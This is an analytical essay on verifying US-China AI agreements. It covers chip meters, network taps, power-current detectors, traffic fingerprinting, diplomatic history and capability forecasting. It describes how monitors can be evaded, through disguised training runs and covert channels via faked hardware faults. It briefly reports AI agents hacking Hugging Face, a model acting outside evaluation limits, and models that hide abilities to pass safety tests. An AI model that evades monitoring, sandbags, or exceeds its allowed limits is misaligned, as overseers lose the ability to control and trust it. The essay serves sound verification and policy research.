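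Because the same chip does the computing and produces the evidence, a flaw in the chip undermines the evidence. Such flaws are common. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

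Ansari compares three ways to build a meter into the hardware. The cheapest would be to use the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips, but engineers designed them for finding bugs, and an operator could probably tamper with them. The second spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of its transistors. The third puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in or out. Ansari prefers the enclosure for international agreements because it is easier to protect, but nobody has shown how much it would slow the chip down.

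A government laboratory can cut open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam. Doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, so Ansari worries more about a back door added during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in the production run. To check for one, a verifier could strip randomly chosen chips layer by layer and scan them under an electron microscope, though a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Ansari thinks a realistic goal is to ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find later, even if nothing can prevent it.

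### Devices outside the chip

Operators can attach external devices to chips they already own, and engineers can design the devices for security without worrying about speed. The devices can also be simple enough for both sides to take samples apart and examine them. But a verifier who watches a chip from outside has to infer what it is doing, which leaves a margin of error. The most precise version might need a device for every chip, or millions in total.

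Network taps copy some of the data passing along a cable. Chips in the same server exchange data over very fast proprietary links, and tapping those would require new hardware designs. The links between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second. Even so, a tap that recorded everything on one of them would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record a random sample instead. Verifiers would also need a way to work out from this sample which program had been running, which Baker and colleagues listed as an unsolved problem in 2025.

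Physical sensors provide cruder information. Verifiers would look for chips that use more power than their declared work needs or take suspiciously long to finish it. Power alone is a poor measure of computing, because a chip may use anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its capacity, depending on the task and the software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator also controls the number formats and clock speeds, which affect how much computing a chip does per watt. A power meter can't confirm that the declared work ran, so verifiers would still need re-execution or a mathematical proof.

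Electrical measurements can still distinguish one kind of work from another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a sensor clamped around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson built a detector of abnormal activity using some of the recordings of permitted work, which meant answering users or sitting idle, and no examples of training. On the test day, the chip switched from answering users to training 188 times, for between 5 seconds and 4 minutes each time. The detector caught every episode, with a typical delay of 3 seconds.

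The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large secret run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms.

The recordings of permitted work are the method's weak point. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A verifier would therefore have to watch the operator closely during those recordings. Kimpson also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights, and did not test the method against an operator who adjusted its disguise to fool the detector.

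Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, trained detectors on labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden work. The detectors were 97 and 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions. Against one disguise that was not in the examples, the detection rate fell to 43 per cent in one study and to between 48 and 88 per cent in the other. An additional test raised the second detector's rate to at least 98 per cent.

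### People, and why independence matters

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need no new hardware. Large AI projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 of its staff for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people for its early Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, because they can't report a false declaration if they don't know what it said. Employees would also meet verifiers regularly in person, so that the state could not easily cut off contact.

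The interviews could use the same short list of approved questions, to limit what staff might reveal by accident. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, which governments could abuse. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other state's permission, but a third country would have to take their findings on trust. It might reason that the United States and China each have a strong incentive to catch the other cheating.

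These layers also make the technical ones harder to defeat. Someone who secretly changes a chip's design usually has to get the change through several approvals and physical tests, so many people could learn about it.

Adding layers helps most when they don't share a weakness. Suppose taps and sensors each have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If they fail independently, using both raises the chance to 84 per cent. But both may send their data to the same trusted cluster for analysis. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the other state has compromised the cluster, which would make both methods fail, the chance of detection falls to 67 per cent. Interviews don't depend on the cluster, so even a mediocre interview programme could add more than a third device that does.

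### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

A verifier could also put taps only where data enters or leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026, describes a device that calculates fingerprints of all this traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier, while the operator stores the traffic. The verifier can later choose any fingerprint and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks whether it produces the same fingerprint. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

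The design works without a processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so each side receives its own copy of the signal and can check the other's equipment. This lets the operator see that only fingerprints reach the verifier, and lets the verifier see that nobody has altered them. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a secret number, both reveal theirs, and the device combines them so that neither side can control the result.

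Random numbers are necessary because ordinary internet traffic has many places to hide a message. An outside user could signal to the data centre by choosing one connection number over another. At 1,000 requests a second, this would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The device overwrites these numbers and sends the data on at fixed intervals, so that timing can't carry a message either. An operator could still stop an answer partway through, blame a hardware fault, and use the stopping point as a code. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, this method would carry only about a thousand bits a day.

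The operator also needs protection from the verifier. If each fingerprint covered only a word or two, the verifier could fingerprint all the likely words and look for matches. Making each fingerprint cover at least ten tokens would make such guessing impractical.

Storing a year of traffic for a cluster of 100,000 chips would require about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. This estimate is deliberately high and ignores compression. A small demonstration device would cost about as much as paying a few engineers for several months.

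As of the June paper, nobody had built one. The researchers had run a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second. A single typical cable at the edge of a data centre is about 2,500 times faster. Other teams have built hardware that performs separate parts of the job at full speed.

The device would make it difficult to get the results of a secret computation out of the data centre, but it would not stop the computation itself. It would work only if no radio signal, power line or employee could carry the results past it. A stolen or secretly trained model is a very large file, but the answer to a military question might fit in a few thousand bits, which the operator could send out through faked hardware faults in less than a week.

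Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler approach of slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128 would have fast links to one another but a slow link to everything else. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the group needs to send only about a megabyte a second to answer users with text. For groups to train a trillion-weight model together, they would have to exchange about two terabytes at a time, and each exchange would take 23 days at that speed.

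Better training methods have already made slow links less of a barrier. Some need only a hundredth of the usual communication, according to Ansari, and one project that trained a model across continents exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Even with a hundredfold reduction, each exchange would take more than five hours for a model with a trillion weights, but only about three minutes for one with 10 billion. Slow links would therefore hinder the largest training runs but not stop smaller ones.

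### Which safety claims these methods can support

A state could use these methods to support a claim that no declared data centre had trained a model above an agreed size. Re-execution would confirm the declared work, and verifiers could then calculate how much computing was left for a forbidden run. They would have to add up the remainders from every site, because ten sites with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained at each could together complete a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They would also have to account for work other than AI, such as weather simulation, that can run on the same chips. These totals would not include chips outside the monitored system.

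A claim that a company serves only approved models is easier to check. Verifiers can choose past requests at random, run the approved model on them and compare its answers with the recorded ones. Users might object to the company keeping their conversations for this purpose, even if nobody reads them outside the secure facility.

In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a company working on these tools gives similar examples, including showing that particular chips are used only to answer users, never to train models, and that training uses agreed code and data.

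Even when a limit on training is fully verified, a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer, or train a smaller model by distillation. Ansari lists both as ways around a threshold.

None of these methods can show that a model is harmless. Even if re-execution proves that a developer trained a model on exactly the data it declared, the model could still have learned to break into computer networks from permitted textbooks and code. Verifiers can also run safety tests on the same weights in the trusted cluster, but a model that hides its abilities could still pass.

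### How close the technology is

In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 hardware measures by how ready they were. Some that rely on cloud companies' records, trade data or site visits could start immediately, and software for locating chips was nearly ready. Re-execution of training, computing meters inside chips and the sealed-enclosure design still needed research. The measures most needed for an international treaty were generally the least developed. Ansari also noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Kimpson's experiment began to address that question in November, though with only one chip.

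Prototypes exist but are small. Amodo, which hosted the chip for Kimpson's experiment, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so its findings should be more convincing than a developer's own. Amodo's article describes both projects, and Amodo has an interest in presenting the field as promising.

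Publicly reported funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure processors that monitor AI chips. They expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware methods in 2025, some of it for purposes other than verification. Even the higher total is less than the estimated cost of the hard drives for one fingerprinted cluster. Political interest has since grown. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

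External devices will probably be ready before features built into chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in less than two years. Two years later, Amodo was still describing its own external system as a pilot. Ansari cites an estimate that features inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough data centres had the new chips. On that estimate, if chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the features would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

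## Agreeing terms that rival states can accept

Engineers could finish a monitoring device years before any government lets a rival install it. The access that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also expose its secrets or show an enemy what to attack. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is why arms control is so rare. Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*.

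A state will restrain itself only if it can see enough of its rival's activity to be fairly sure that the rival is doing the same. But it will also limit what the rival can see, because too much exposure would do it more harm than the agreement would do it good. Suppose the United States wants enough access for an 80 per cent chance of catching a secret training run, and China will accept only enough for a 50 per cent chance. They will fail to agree, even if both want a limit on training and neither intends to cheat.

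The problem is worst when outsiders can't see much on their own and when forbidden and permitted work share a building. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and have one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and its factory may hold many trade secrets.

A large data centre is easy to see, but its chips may be used for commercial services, permitted research and intelligence work. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state could assemble computing power in a crisis and which buildings are used for secret work. A government that fears sabotage would worry that an adversary could use this information to choose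 targets.

Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that inspectors learn whether the state is complying without receiving the surrounding information, and the state can check what they collected and kept. Fingerprinting devices and sealed clusters are attempts to achieve this. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley regards the claim that filtering would work against a hostile state as conjecture.

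Better analysis may make an agreement harder to reach. Software that detects a forbidden training run could also reveal a laboratory's research schedule from a series of innocent-looking reports, and the inspecting state could keep those reports to analyse later with better software. The inspected state would therefore hand over less. Critics in the inspecting state would point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, which would increase the inspected state's fear of spying. Daley expects this cycle to be especially strong in AI, although no AI agreement exists to test this prediction.

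### What the superpowers accepted in 1963 and 1987

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five inspections might not have been enough to secure a treaty.

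The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could monitor largely from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well, since the superpowers agreed to ban only the tests they could verify without on-site visits.

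Three and seven both reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific results. Opponents of a full ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how often a state could find suitable rock, dig the cavity and avoid leaving other traces. Similarly, an opponent of an AI agreement could assume that a developer can split a training run among hundreds of small sites without any drawback, while a supporter could assume that this is impossible.

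The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspection. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors were stationed in Utah. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so a single forbidden missile would have proved a violation. Inspectors worked at the factory gate, where they could measure large containers and look inside some of them, so they learned little about how the factory made its missiles.

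The United States also discovered how much access it was willing to give. American negotiators had called for short-notice inspections anywhere, but they dropped the demand when the Soviets became more willing to accept intrusive inspections, because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors entering secret American sites.

An AI agreement could copy the 1987 INF Treaty's practice of posting inspectors at the gates of missile plants. If a state declared that a data centre only answered users' requests, taps on its network cables might confirm much of this without showing inspectors the model. But a model, unlike a missile, can be carried out on a hard drive, so the treaty is a better precedent for rules about buildings and chips than for rules about what models can do.

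### US-China talks in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced an AI dialogue between the two governments as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no parallel statement. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it.

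The two governments' accounts of that summit differed on other subjects too. The White House said both sides agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Chinese statements affirmed neither. One government's report that the other agreed to something is therefore weak evidence that the other did.

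On 20 September, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, and that Washington had proposed a system for them to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first dialogue had taken place (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

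After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a planned channel for AI incidents. Its fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of AI. China's foreign ministry reported the same two results, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), so this agreement is better corroborated than the one in May. The announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

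Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. China gave AI one line in its official account, saying that the countries should strengthen communication, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that both leaders thought some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, had hoped for more from talks that were supposed to be consequential. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

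None of these public statements about AI mentions verification, and neither government has publicly put it on the agenda, though officials may have raised it privately. An incident channel does not require verification, because each side decides what to report and the other can only listen.

Trump has also spoken against the kind of agreement that would need verification. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice, and claimed in the same post that China also wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

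### A promise that outsiders cannot check

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The one line on AI in China's official account, which Thorbecke quotes, did not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

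Even Bessent's own descriptions of the agreement differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Under the second version, an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself if the attack was not part of a major operation.

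Even a precisely worded rule requiring human approval of each attack would be hard to verify. An officer who approves 500 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each, and might satisfy the rule without making any real decision. A drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the wait overnight. The best evidence would be logs of who approved each attack and what they saw at the time, but these are among the records that armed forces least want a rival to read.

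The promise may still be useful, because officers on both sides could cite it when they object to an autonomous weapon. But if China or the United States broke it, the other would probably find out only from a spy, a leak or the wreckage of an attack.

### What earlier cooperation achieved

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, the Asia Society called this the only concrete AI understanding between the United States and China. It is no easier to check than the Shenzhen promise, but both presidents affirmed it, and it covers one kind of decision.

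American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington. The Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, since diplomats and White House officials ran the talks while the people who knew how to test models had little authority. The problem remains on both sides. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but no American agency is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for talks with China about reducing risk. China has no evaluator with clear authority.

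American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists cooperated in the 1990s on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and they demonstrated equipment for this work together in Beijing in 1998. The programme collapsed after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The equipment was useful to both countries, but contact between their weapons laboratories became politically impossible once it looked like an opportunity for spying.

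A later project, in which the United States and China helped Ghana and Nigeria convert Chinese-built research reactors from highly enriched uranium to a safer fuel in 2017 and 2018, lasted long enough to succeed. Highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs, and both superpowers wanted to keep it away from terrorists. Neither had to open its own weapons programme. The Asia Society suggests that AI talks might similarly make early progress on preventing the spread of biological and nuclear weapons, because neither side wants other countries or groups to acquire them.

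Direct lines between the US and Chinese governments have a poor record. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The planned AI channel would need named officials who answer at any hour and have permission to share useful information.

Shih and colleagues also draw on past cooperation and recommend research that both countries can trust. The history of the nuclear test ban supports starting early, because an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the comprehensive treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

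### AI companies ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which a developer could support without wanting to slow down yet. Amodo argues that such tools would let the United States and China set a pace without trusting each other.

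Some of the companies' leaders went further in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of development so that safety research could catch up. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, he proposed moving in stages, as Roytburg reports. Countries would first make modest agreements that none of them would oppose, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would then set up ways to check that each was keeping its promises, and last a worldwide alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the council that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

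The same leaders have commercial interests in the rules. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, could easily meet demands for extensive testing and verification, while makers of open-weight models might struggle. The request for tools is still evidence that the companies facing inspection do not all regard verification as impossible or unacceptable. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says that safety research needs time more than anything else. Before the September talks, it urged the two presidents to issue a joint statement, which they could do long before any monitoring equipment is ready.

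### How Chinese officials and scholars see the bargain

Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". It sees calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that Americans are debating. To anyone who holds these views, a freeze at today's level would look like an agreement to stay behind.

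Chinese officials also rank the dangers differently. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that when state security minister Chen Yixin wrote about AI in September, his top concern was the use of deepfakes and influence campaigns to damage social stability, followed by cyberattacks. He did not mention human extinction. An American proposal that dealt only with runaway AI would therefore leave out much of what Beijing wants from an agreement.

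The positions have moved closer in some respects. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, explicitly added loss of control to its list of risks. Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation to keep all countries safe. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says Beijing has a more immediate motive, because American companies might build powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Rules on misuse and crisis communication could reduce that danger.

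Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that an incident channel would require only an admission that both countries share weaknesses, not strategic trust. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) consider the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising. Asia Times, however, reports that Chinese state media and analysts believed Washington sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected Washington to tighten controls on China anyway.

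If Washington proposed counting Chinese chips, Beijing might suspect it of wanting the data to improve US export controls. To be acceptable, an agreement might need to ban that use of inspection data, but inspectors would still know what they had seen.

### Starting with narrow cooperation

Many specialists would start with information that each side can safely share and leave limits on AI for later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited exchanges about new threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a similar approach "selective sharing" and would begin with incidents that are already public.

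Recent incidents would give the United States and China plenty to discuss. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers later found Moonshot's Kimi K3 acting outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). If American agents attacked a Chinese company in the same way, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A prompt call with technical details that Chinese engineers could check in their own network logs would help prevent that.

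James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doubts that arms control is the right model at this stage. The United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, so Lewis prefers to discuss standards and guidelines. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground that talks could build on.

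This approach is clearly weak because it does not address the most dangerous work. Two governments could exchange incident reports for years while each trained models that frightened the other. Supporters would reply that governments need working contacts and shared definitions before they can negotiate anything stricter. The Geneva talks show that such contacts easily disappear when no institution depends on them.

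### Halting the most dangerous development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop dangerous advances in AI until development could continue without catastrophic risk. The coalition would restrict the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues consider verification essential because the members would not trust one another.

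A halt on all large training runs would make inspection easier in one way, because inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a particular run produced an acceptable model. Finding a run would be enough to prove a violation, as with the missiles banned by the 1987 INF Treaty. But the chips would still run permitted applications, so inspectors would need to know what they were computing. Restricting research would also require access to people and small clusters, which are much harder to watch than large data centres.

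Critics can also object that a halt would keep the two countries in their current positions. The leader might fear that its rival would cheat secretly and erase its advantage, and the country behind would give up its chance to overtake. Scher and colleagues' case depends on both governments believing that the danger of superintelligence outweighs those losses. In late 2026 neither government had publicly expressed a view close to that. A serious accident could change their minds quickly, so it would be better to test the inspection methods before one happens.

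Daley examines a more modest agreement, in which each side would declare training runs above a certain size and let the other monitor them. Both could keep building stronger models, but each would have warning of what the other was doing. The agreement is most attractive when neither side expects a small lead to last, because a country that expected a lead to give it permanent dominance would have little reason to warn its rival.

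### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. If one country seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, a rival could secretly disrupt the system's training and, if that failed, attack the project's data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try for dominance. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

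Governments could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI programme without signing anything or admitting inspectors, but they would still need to know which site matters, how close the project is to a dangerous capability, and whether copies of the model exist elsewhere. If American intelligence had only a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret Chinese project in time, the threat would have at least a 70 per cent chance of failing, and Beijing might guess this.

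Errors would also be more dangerous than under an inspection agreement. A government that mistakes a commercial training run for a bid for dominance could start a war by attacking the project. Both sides would have reason to hide or scatter their computers, which would make later verification harder. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the need for transparency and suggest inspections in which an AI system examines secret code and reports only whether the project obeys agreed limits. Their strategy would therefore benefit from the same filtering technology as a treaty would.

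### Expecting the other side to cheat

Some Americans think any agreement would restrain only the United States. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and they believe the Chinese government probably knew about it. Beijing rejects the charge. Bessent says a continuing American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing also has reasons for doubt. In 2018, for example, the United States withdrew from a nuclear agreement with Iran that inspectors said Iran was keeping.

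How likely a state is to cheat depends partly on what it can gain. Let G be its gain from cheating undetected, L its loss if caught, and d the chance of detection. If it cares only about the expected result, it will cheat when

(1 − d)G > dL, or in other words when d < G ÷ (G + L).

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, a detection chance above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be above 90 per cent. A government that believes secret AI work could give it permanent dominance might value the gain so highly that no realistic inspection scheme would deter it.

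This is the pessimists' best argument, but it depends on how much a state could gain from a secret project. A project with a small share of the chips may have little chance of winning permanent dominance. A state can also raise L by agreeing in advance to serious penalties. The formula also leaves out the danger that a state might lose control of its own secret system. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew under a treaty with no inspections, so it is stronger evidence against unverified promises than against verified ones.

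Distrust may also lead officials to make demands that no rival can meet. If they treat a clean inspection as proof that the rival has hidden its work well, no evidence could change their minds. It is fairer to ask them before the inspection which findings would make them more confident.

### What should follow a suspicious finding

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to declare all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Chinese satellites find an undeclared building in Texas with enough cooling for 10 MW of computers. Fitted with the newest Nvidia chips, it could have the computing power of about 12,000 H100s. A training run using 40 per cent of that power would reach the threshold in 24 days.

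Beijing would first ask Washington to explain the site through an agreed channel. The site might be a cryptocurrency mine, or an American official might have left it off a list. Washington should have to answer within days, with something Beijing can check, such as the owner's name, a power contract or a list of the equipment. This stage should be private, because a government accused in public will find it harder to admit a mistake.

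If the answer did not fit the evidence, Beijing could demand a visit. Three days for a reply, five to admit inspectors and seven to analyse what they found would take up 15 of the 24 days. But the satellite might not have photographed the site until two weeks after it started work, in which case the findings would come too late. The agreement could require the site to stop while inspectors investigated, and satellites could check whether the cooling fans had stopped. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, an innocent owner would lose about $600,000 a day. The accuser could agree to repay this, which would also discourage frivolous accusations.

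Daley proposes a jointly run technical body to receive monitoring reports, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looks wrong. For the most sensitive disputes, a panel that both countries trust could keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. The countries would have to choose the panel before the first dispute, since each would reject the other's candidates once it knew what they would be judging.

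Evidence is harder to disclose when it comes from spies. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the 1987 treaty banned. It did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, and it did not explain how it thought Russia had disguised the tests until November 2018. Russia denied the charge throughout. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspector could settle the matter. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

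A state accusing another over its AI programme could show some evidence, such as commercial satellite images or public trade records, without exposing a spy. It could use a secret tip to decide where to look, then gather separate evidence to publish. Other countries would be more likely to believe a finding that their own analysts could reproduce.

The response to a suspected violation should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm the violation could do. An unexplained building might justify extra inspections. For a proven violation, Daley suggests suspending the offender's access to the other state's market. If the offender had already trained a dangerous model and copied it, penalties would not remove the copies, so the other state would also have to warn its allies and strengthen its defences.

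Both governments should agree on these steps before they need them, including what counts as a serious breach. Otherwise officials would be arguing about the rules while training continued at the suspected site. Both governments would also need legal power over the companies involved. Beijing's complaint about the building in Texas would achieve little if the White House could not make the owner admit inspectors.

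## Judging how close a programme is to catastrophic capability

A government needs some idea of how soon a rival's AI programme could do serious damage before it can decide how to respond. Its evidence will be incomplete, so it should estimate a range of dates for when the programme could gain a particular ability. Officials can later check such a forecast and learn from their mistakes, which is harder to do with a vague warning that China is catching up fast.

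Nobody can directly test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, so estimators need a substitute test. One candidate is taking over Zero Energy, a fairly well-defended simulated company network, which two OpenAI models did in British government tests. A model that can do this with its safeguards off may still be unable to black out a country. Estimators will raise the alarm too early if the substitute is too easy, and too late if they wait for proof that a model can cause a catastrophe.

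The capability lag that American and British testers have measured is a reasonable place to start. But it is the gap between released models, and a developer can use a model as soon as it works. If the lag between releases is L months and the foreign developer keeps its model to itself for H months before release, the foreign programme gains the ability L − H months after the leader's release.

The leader also holds models back before release. To compare what the two sides have in their laboratories, an estimator has to add the leader's delay to the release lag, L, and subtract the follower's delay. If American companies held their models for three months and Chinese companies held theirs for one month, a six-month lag between releases would mean an eight-month gap between laboratories.

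### Models that nobody has released

On 15 July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it Model 2 and rates it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, though worse in some areas. Five weeks earlier, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had published its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5. A foreign analyst who judged Anthropic by Mythos 5 in mid-July would therefore have underestimated the company's capabilities only slightly.

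Other American cases also suggest delays of weeks or a few months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was already attacking targets in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and the company released the finished model in February. In July, OpenAI was running what it called a "highly-persistent internal model" alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies chose to disclose these cases, which do not show what was still in training.

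There is less evidence about Chinese programmes. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing it. Anthropic's policy essay *2028* (May 2026) says that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving from open release to keeping their best models proprietary. Foreign testers could still query proprietary models that were on sale, but they would have fewer weights to download. The essay also mentions DeepSeek models that the Chinese armed forces use to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is evidence of what the armed forces buy, but it doesn't show whether they train stronger models of their own.

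### Working out a date

The dates below are estimates of when a Chinese developer will have a model, released or not, that can take over Zero Energy. They assume that the American achievement dates from 1 December 2026, about when Britain's AI Security Institute announced it. The OpenAI models are somewhat older, and counting from their age instead would move all the dates earlier by the same amount.

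Tests of cyber and general ability have put Chinese models between four and nine months behind, so six months is a fair central estimate of the lag between releases. One month seems a reasonable estimate of how long a Chinese developer holds a model back before releasing it, with a range of two weeks to three months.

The other adjustments should cover only changes from past conditions, because the measured lag already includes the effects of the chips, algorithms and copying that Chinese developers have relied on so far. Subtracting a few more months for distillation, for example, would count it twice.

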